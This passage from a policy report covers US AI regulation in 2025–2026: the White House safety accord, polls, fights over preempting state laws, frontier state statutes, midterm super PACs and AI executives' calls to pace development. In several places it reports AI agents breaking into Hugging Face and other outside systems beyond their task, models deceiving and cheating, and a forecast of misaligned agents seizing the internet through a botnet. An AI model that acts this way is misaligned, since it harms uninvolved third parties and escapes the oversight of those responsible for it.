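The accord covers much more than the June order. It applies during training as well as before release, includes biological and chemical risks, and deals with models that misbehave on their own. The administration had left loss of control out of CAISI's instructions in 2025, but it was now asking companies to guard against one form of it.

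The weakness is that the auditors' findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them, send them to the government or stop training a dangerous model. The accord is more specific than the Seoul commitments about who checks the controls, but unlike them it has no threshold at which a company must stop.

Outside audits are also limited by the access the auditors get, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's study show. The board committees may not be very independent either. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

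Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was also considering a 10-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense.

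The signatories and Trump's advisers interpreted the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as settled.

### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The change covers official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The existing legal definitions of AI still apply until lawmakers adopt a new one (Dickey, *AI by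 any other name?*).

The new name is confusing because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. If officials also use the word for a chatbot that answers tax questions, it becomes harder to warn about the hypothetical system or write a law that applies only to it.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still saying "AI" in early December. On 4 December, Trump defended the new term, superintelligence, as more accurate, but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

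### Voluntary, mandatory and enforceable

An arrangement is mandatory if a rule requires companies to take part, and voluntary otherwise. It is enforceable if someone can detect when a company breaks its obligations and impose a consequence. A mandatory arrangement can be barely enforceable, for example if no official checks whether companies comply.

| Measure | Must companies take part? | What they do | Who can act against a company that doesn't comply? |
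|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Yes, above a computing threshold | Report training plans, security measures and test results | The federal government, using penalties in the Defense Production Act |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | Give the government access for up to 30 days | Nobody |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No; six companies chose to sign | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Only the company's own board |
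| EU AI Act, for comparison | Yes, if they sell the most capable models in Europe | Assess and reduce severe risks, report incidents | The European Commission, with fines and limits on sales |

Companies may feel less free to refuse than the table suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the June order "voluntary in form" and noted that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, Ropes & Gray, 2026). A developer that hopes to sell to the government, or needs its help with permits or exports, has good reason to cooperate. The pressure is weaker on companies that want nothing from the government, and it depends on what officials want at the time.

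The administration could have made safety promises enforceable without requiring licences by writing them into government contracts. Trump had done this for political neutrality in his 2025 order against "woke" AI. He did not make outside safety audits a condition of government contracts in the June order.

Courts can also punish a company without a rule specific to AI. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The threat of such lawsuits gives developers a reason to be careful, but courts can act only after an accident.

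### Can companies police themselves?

There is a reasonable case for self-policing, even after the break-ins. Developers know their models much better than officials do and can improve a safeguard in days, while a regulation may take years. They also lose customers if their products are dangerous. "Safety is how trust is earned", Huang said at the White House, as quoted by Basu. Voluntary cooperation had already produced some good results. For example, CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI quickly fixed them.

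But companies had all these advantages and incentives before the summer of 2026, and their agents still escaped. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the knowledge that supporters of self-policing rely on but did not act on it in time.

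Companies also bear only part of the harm they cause. Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's test, and most victims of a much worse accident would have no connection to the developer. Competition makes this worse by tempting companies, like rival countries, to skip tests. An agreement removes that temptation only if each company can see that the others are complying, but the accord's auditors report privately to each company's board.

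Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. After the Seoul summit, some published their safety frameworks late and others published none. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs, but neither signed the accord.

The break-ins show that a company's own controls can fail without anyone outside noticing at first, which is a strong argument for requiring companies to report serious incidents promptly. This requirement would cost very little and would leave developers free to choose their own safeguards. The break-ins do not prove that a law would have worked better, though, because the EU had binding rules and still learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

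### Reversal or continuation?

PPC Land described the June order as a revival of the safety review that Trump had abolished, and called its logic "structurally identical". The comparison is partly right, because both presidents wanted to know about powerful models before their public release. Trump's framework goes further in one respect, since officials can test a model themselves instead of reading the company's results. But Biden's reporting duty was mandatory for every company above the threshold.

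Institutions changed more than rules did. The NSA now decides which models are dangerous enough for special treatment, and the government has a process for getting early access to them. The law firm Ropes & Gray called this the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release, although CAISI's agreements already allowed such tests. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Skadden, 2026) says the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

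There is a precedent for following voluntary commitments with requirements. The Biden administration also began with voluntary commitments, and in September 2023 it added eight companies to an earlier group (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, White House, 2023). The next month, Biden signed an executive order that made some reporting mandatory.

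So far, however, Trump's policy in 2026 mainly continues the turn. His administration took the dangers more seriously than it had in 2025, and by September it had acknowledged that models could cause harm without a human attacker. But it still treated any binding duty on developers as a barrier to innovation. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports, remains in force, so Trump could restore the requirement with a new order without waiting for Congress.

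## Public support for regulation and the attempt to stop state AI laws

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI in 2025 and 2026, while the Trump administration was removing federal rules and trying to stop states from writing their own. Congress repeatedly failed to block state AI laws, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models. Public opinion helps explain both outcomes, but less than the size of the majorities suggests.

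### What people told pollsters

Gallup's question was the most useful because respondents had to weigh safety rules against faster AI development. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of US adults in a 2025 survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Most respondents (79%) also thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

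Surveys in 2026 asked simpler questions and found somewhat smaller majorities. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% supported more regulation and 12% supported less.

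| Survey | Opinion | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |

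Navigator is a progressive pollster, but its politics probably don't explain the result. In September Rasmussen Reports, a firm popular with conservatives, also found that nearly two-thirds of voters favour government regulation (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

Republicans seem to view AI regulation differently from other regulation. In November 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked likely voters whether they worried more about too much regulation or too little (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). Among Republicans, 61% worried more about too much regulation of business in general, but 62% worried more about too little regulation of AI. Demand Progress opposes the technology companies, but the same people answered both questions, so the choice of sample can't easily explain the difference.

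The British and European publics held similar views. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier. British ministers postponed their frontier AI bill a few months after the survey came out. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of EU citizens agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency, but this question was about employers and the result is weak evidence of opinion on frontier models.

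Americans became more wary of AI and more supportive of regulating it. In 2024, before the turn was under way in Washington, the Pew Research Center found that 58% of US adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In Navigator's polling, the share who wanted more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by March 2026 Americans were using AI more but liking it less. The June survey in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) also found that people had become less optimistic about AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

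### What the surveys cannot show

People give up nothing by telling a pollster they support regulation. Even Gallup's question did not say how much slower AI would develop, or what respondents might lose as a result, such as a pay rise or a new medicine. Some of the 80% would presumably change their minds if they knew this, but nobody has measured how many.

Pollsters also rarely ask about particular rules. Vigers and Lall point out that Gallup did not explore which ones people wanted to keep. When Navigator Research asked Americans to choose their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security. That answer combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and a threat to humanity, so it does not separate people worried about scams from people worried about extinction. These surveys are therefore good evidence that people want AI regulated, but only weak evidence that they want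 rules against catastrophe in particular.

The best reason for a politician to ignore the majorities who favored regulation was that few voters considered AI a top issue, so a member of Congress who voted against AI regulation in 2025 was unlikely to lose a seat over it. In December 2025 only 7% of Americans named AI among the five issues the president and Congress should concentrate on. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, after AI agents had broken into several outside systems and the heads of AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown. By then about as many people named AI as named crime or taxes, but 61% named inflation.

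It was also unclear which party would benefit. Rasmussen Reports found that the Democrats had a significant advantage on AI, but in the AP-NORC poll, taken within a week of Rasmussen's report, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### One week, two majorities

Answers also depend on how pollsters ask the question. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that support tends to rise when people hear about specific risks. The answer options can matter even more, as two polls from the same week of November 2025 show. Congress was then considering whether to block state AI laws, and groups on opposite sides each commissioned a poll. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, published its results in *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Demand Progress commissioned the other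 poll.

| Poll | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, 22–24 November, 1,978 registered voters | A single national development policy | 71% |
| | Fifty states mandating their own development policies | 29% |
| Demand Progress, 24–25 November, 1,529 likely voters | A single national standard that states may not add to | 34% |
| | A national minimum that states may add to | 53% |
| | Not sure | 13% |

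TechNet reported that a large majority wanted one national policy, while Demand Progress reported that only a third did. Both results can be right, because TechNet's question had no good answer for people who want a national minimum with stricter rules in some states. They would probably choose the national policy, since the alternative seems to be fifty state policies and no federal one. TechNet also didn't mention that states would lose power.

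If the two groups of voters were alike, at most 47% of them (the 34% plus everyone who was unsure) wanted a national standard that states could not add to, so at least a third of TechNet's 71% preferred something else. TechNet's own poll supports this reading, because 70% of respondents agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

The Demand Progress question also had problems. It came near the end of the survey, after several questions about a Republican plan to block state laws, and only 1,529 of the 2,257 participants answered it. But the order of questions seems to matter less than the options offered. TechNet asked its question twice, before and after a series of statements that mostly favoured a national standard, and support rose by only four points.

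TechNet's president, Linda Moore, nevertheless used an earlier version of the poll in an article about whether Congress should pause state AI laws. Moore wrote that 76% of voters supported a single national policy. That was the result after respondents were given the statements, and the poll had not asked about a pause.

### The ten-year moratorium

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress normally does this by setting a national standard, but in 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI laws without one. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, later wrote that the bill would have replaced these laws with "essentially nothing".

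The moratorium would have affected much more than frontier models. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, gives as examples a Utah law against advertising to users of mental health chatbots, laws that make AI companions disclose that they are not human, and bans on pornographic deepfakes. Because the moratorium was so broad, people with no interest in catastrophic risk also opposed it, including many conservatives worried about children.

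In June, the Institute for Family Studies asked 763 voters about legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", without giving them any arguments. Of these voters, 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. A larger poll in May, reported in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), found 59% opposed, with Republicans against it by 50% to 31%.

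Senate Republicans softened the plan. States could still regulate AI, but those that did would lose access to $500 million of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. The Senate removed the provision anyway on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1.

Senators disliked the idea less than that vote suggests. A compromise between Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, and fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn had just collapsed. Once the provision was certain to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

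House Republican leaders tried again in November, circulating new language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump supported the attempt and said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted by Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The idea remained unpopular with voters. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* that month, 57% opposed using the defence bill to block state laws and 19% supported it. Trump's voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with a third unsure. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial", and Republicans left it out of the bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

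### The December 2025 order and the Colorado case

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one put pressure on states in other ways. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish within 90 days a list of the state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, a more specific threat than the one about funding in America's AI Action Plan. The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a national law that would override state AI laws except on some subjects, including child safety.

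New York's governor signed a frontier AI law later that month despite the threats. The Commerce Department missed the deadline for its review. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted in May that the review was still unpublished, so companies and states could not tell which laws were at risk.

The Justice Department intervened against a state AI law for the first time in Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's 2024 law was the first comprehensive American statute on algorithmic discrimination. It required developers of AI used for decisions on jobs, schooling, loans, health care and housing to disclose information and reduce the risk of discrimination, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued over the law on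 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that an AI model is a protected form of expression. The department moved to join the case on 24 April.

The Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity. By October 2026 the only remaining duty in Colorado was disclosure, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

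The case gives little indication of whether the frontier laws would survive in court. Those laws do not mention race or sex, so the equal protection argument does not apply to them. xAI's free speech argument might apply, because the laws make companies publish safety documents, but governments have long required companies to disclose risks to investors and consumers. The administration may have picked Colorado because the case suited its campaign against "woke" AI, or because the state's law was due to take effect on 30 June.

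### The federal bills of 2026

Congress considered several national AI bills in 2026 but had passed none by early December. Blackburn, who had led the removal of the moratorium, drafted the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create a federal system for evaluating advanced models. The bill had not been formally introduced when the law firm Manatt described it in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

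The most serious attempt in the House came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted stronger oversight. In June they published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have written CAISI, the government's testing centre, into law and set national requirements for frontier developers. In return, Congress would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

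Lawyers and journalists disagreed about what this clause covered. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could displace all three state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that laws such as Illinois's would survive. Illinois will require its first independent audits in 2028, so a three-year override of its law starting in 2026 or early 2027 could have delayed them until at least 2029.

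The Institute for Law & AI joked that the draft was a true compromise because "everyone hates it". It advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action. A September draft by Senate negotiators went further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, and would also override state laws. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until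 Congress had passed safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* described Congress as making no progress.

In 2025, supporters of preemption offered nothing in exchange for ending state AI laws. By September 2026, the concessions senators were discussing included a federal power to stop the release of a model, which no federal official had held even under Biden.

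### What three states enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first of the three frontier AI laws, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, but the Illinois law adds outside audits.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
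| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028, alongside duties similar to the other two |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newer duties in New York and Illinois. All three states made compulsory an idea from the Seoul summit, that developers should write down how they handle severe risks. Under California's SB 53, a company still chooses its own thresholds, but it can be fined for not following what it published. The states also require companies to report serious incidents to them, which Trump's voluntary arrangements do not.

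The penalties are low. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, while the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its revenue. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity, or about a lawsuit that used the broken promise as evidence, than about the fine.

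The states also lack the power senators were discussing in September. One supporter of state regulation said in GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) that an official somewhere should be able to block unsafe behaviour, but acknowledged that none of the state bills gave any official that power.

### The case for one national rule

A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a strict law in one large state can in effect govern the whole country. Texans have no vote in California, so it is somewhat undemocratic for Californians to decide which models Texans can use. Companies also have to track legislation in every state. Moore counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and the industry argues that start-ups can least afford to keep up with them.

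The federal government is also better able to judge the most dangerous capabilities, because it has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks and CAISI already tests models. A state would have to build or hire that expertise. A good national law on catastrophic risk would be better than three state laws.

The argument about cost is weaker for frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. The 1,000 bills covered subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring, and most never became law. The three frontier laws are similar and do not apply to start-ups. A company can write one safety framework for all three and meet New York's reporting deadline, which is the shortest.

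Defenders of state laws mainly object that Congress has no national rule to replace them. Beauclarine Thomas, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told GBH that it was "a question of state action versus no action". A national minimum that states could exceed would avoid this problem, and a majority preferred it in the Demand Progress poll. However, it would not give companies the single set of rules they want. Critics of the Obernolte–Trahan draft complained that it would turn a minimum set by states into a maximum set by Congress.

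The public is less attached to state regulation than defenders of state AI laws might hope. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52% thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI. Common Sense Media found that 73% wanted both the federal government and the states to regulate it. Most people apparently want AI regulated and don't much mind which level of government does it, which is a reason to judge a preemption bill by the strength of its federal rules.

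### Why the states acted and Congress did not

The simplest explanation is that fewer opponents could block a state bill. Democrats controlled the governor's office and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois. A federal bill to regulate AI had to pass a Republican-controlled House, usually win 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and get the signature of a president who considered such rules a barrier to innovation.

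The same obstacles protected the state laws. Jung, who works for the think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill, probably their best chance of passing it, because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress struggles to pass laws of any kind, which helped opponents of preemption as well as opponents of federal regulation.

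Public opinion probably mattered most where politicians had to defend an unpopular vote. A vote to block laws that protect children from chatbots is easy to attack in an advertisement. Failing to pass a frontier AI law is much less visible, especially since 79% of Americans did not count AI among their five main issues even in October 2026. Members of Congress also had reasons other than the polls to hesitate, because companies and safety groups were spending heavily on both sides.

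Majority support for AI regulation was not enough in the states either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a weaker law, and Colorado's duty to reduce discrimination did not last. The frontier AI laws that passed did so in states where one party held power. Their costs fell on a few rich companies, most of which had already promised to do what the laws required.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump wants preemption and can still veto a bill he dislikes, so the two sides have something to trade if Democrats are willing to give up existing state laws.

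## How safety advocates adapted, and when AI companies began asking for law

Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk lost their main federal achievement in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Over the next two years some of them asked for less, some looked for new allies, and some demanded a complete ban on superintelligence. In the second half of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies also began asking for limits on their industry, but by early December Congress had not passed any.

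### What advocates tried after early 2025

Some groups turned to arguments that the new administration already accepted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, supported the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law.

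Others made smaller requests. In 2023 some advocates and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had wanted the government to license the most powerful models. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the advocacy group Encode co-sponsored SB 53, which dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and relied instead on transparency and whistleblower protections. SB 53 became law, and two other states followed. The National Whistleblower Center backed a federal bill to protect AI employees who report dangers, but Congress did not pass it.

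Advocates also found allies who cared more about children or jobs than about extinction. In May 2025 Demand Progress organised a letter against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. More than 100 groups signed it, including the Alphabet Workers Union, and the Senate removed the moratorium six weeks later. The alliance was still active in September 2026, when the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the child safety group Common Sense Media and the consumer group Public Citizen joined safety organisations in asking senators for mandatory standards, independent audits and a national minimum that states could exceed.

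While some groups had moderated their demands, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful systems, but a year later the government had not introduced such a law.

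### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Carson and a former Republican congressman, Chris Stewart, set up a rival network called Public First, which wants stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

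The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores had written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

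Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million, although its network had recently reported $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI that might take their jobs.

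The AI super PACs lost their largest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together and found that they had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They had spent $74.7 million in the races they lost and $28.3 million in those they won. But the cryptocurrency industry accounted for $170 million of the $250 million total (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*), so these figures reflect crypto spending more than AI spending.

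It is hard to tell whether support from the AI industry hurt any candidate, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress and many Republicans would have lost anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, but voters angry about a data centre's electricity use do not necessarily want rules on loss of control of AI.

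### From transparency to speed limits

Amodei asked for stronger regulation as 2026 went on. In January he still thought that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June he wanted to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that AI was moving much faster than politics. He wrote that models could hardly write code four years earlier and now wrote most of it at the leading AI companies.

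Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called for regular public risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer. Both proposals came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot be why Amodei first asked for binding rules.

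On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own forecast, and he runs a company that sells AI, but the agents in July had already attacked targets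 unrelated to their task.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

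Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors today. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction.

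On 30 November several of these leaders spoke out again, and Amodei was the most specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation but still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

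1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example through a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one.
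5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Altman and Brockman were vaguer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman added on X that the limits could rise as people became more confident in the safeguards. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because having to prove that safeguards work would constrain developers if someone independent judged the proof. But a limit that can always rise needs such a judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described the plan as an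 agreement among AI developers.

| Who | Date in 2026 | What they asked for | Who would set or enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,100 employees | 28 July | Tools to pace automated AI development | An international effort with US support |
| Amodei | 12 September | Embedded evaluators and a slower pace | Companies first, then governments |
| Amodei | 30 November | Mandatory tests, power to block models, speed limits | Congress and federal agencies |
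| Altman and Brockman | 30 November | Limits on superintelligence that rise with proven safeguards | Mainly AI developers, by agreement |
| Hassabis | 30 November | Andy Burnham's global pact on human control | Governments, by agreement |

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to go further than their leaders. VandeHei and Allen cite an Axios report that many staff at the two companies thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

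### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that testing and evaluation are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies that build many small, specialised models cannot. Karpf (2026) was also suspicious in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, although he agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

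The argument about cost depends on who has to comply. Amodei's proposals are for frontier developers, and the state laws in New York and California mostly exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them the costs, according to Lawfare. They might be right if, for example, large customers demanded the same paperwork from every supplier. A limit on the whole industry's pace raises a different problem, because it could stop rivals from overtaking the leading company. Lawmakers could check for this by asking whether a rule slows the leader at least as much as its competitors.

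Sacks also said that companies that think AI is moving too fast should slow themselves down. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, made the same point. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future ones.

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals without making them any safer. Amodei wrote that even if most frontier companies were completely safe, a single defector could "put the public at risk". Agreeing to slow down together is also difficult, because some forms of coordination are legally risky without government support. Competition limits how long Anthropic itself waits voluntarily. Amodei suggested that the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

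### Anthropic's leaked bill

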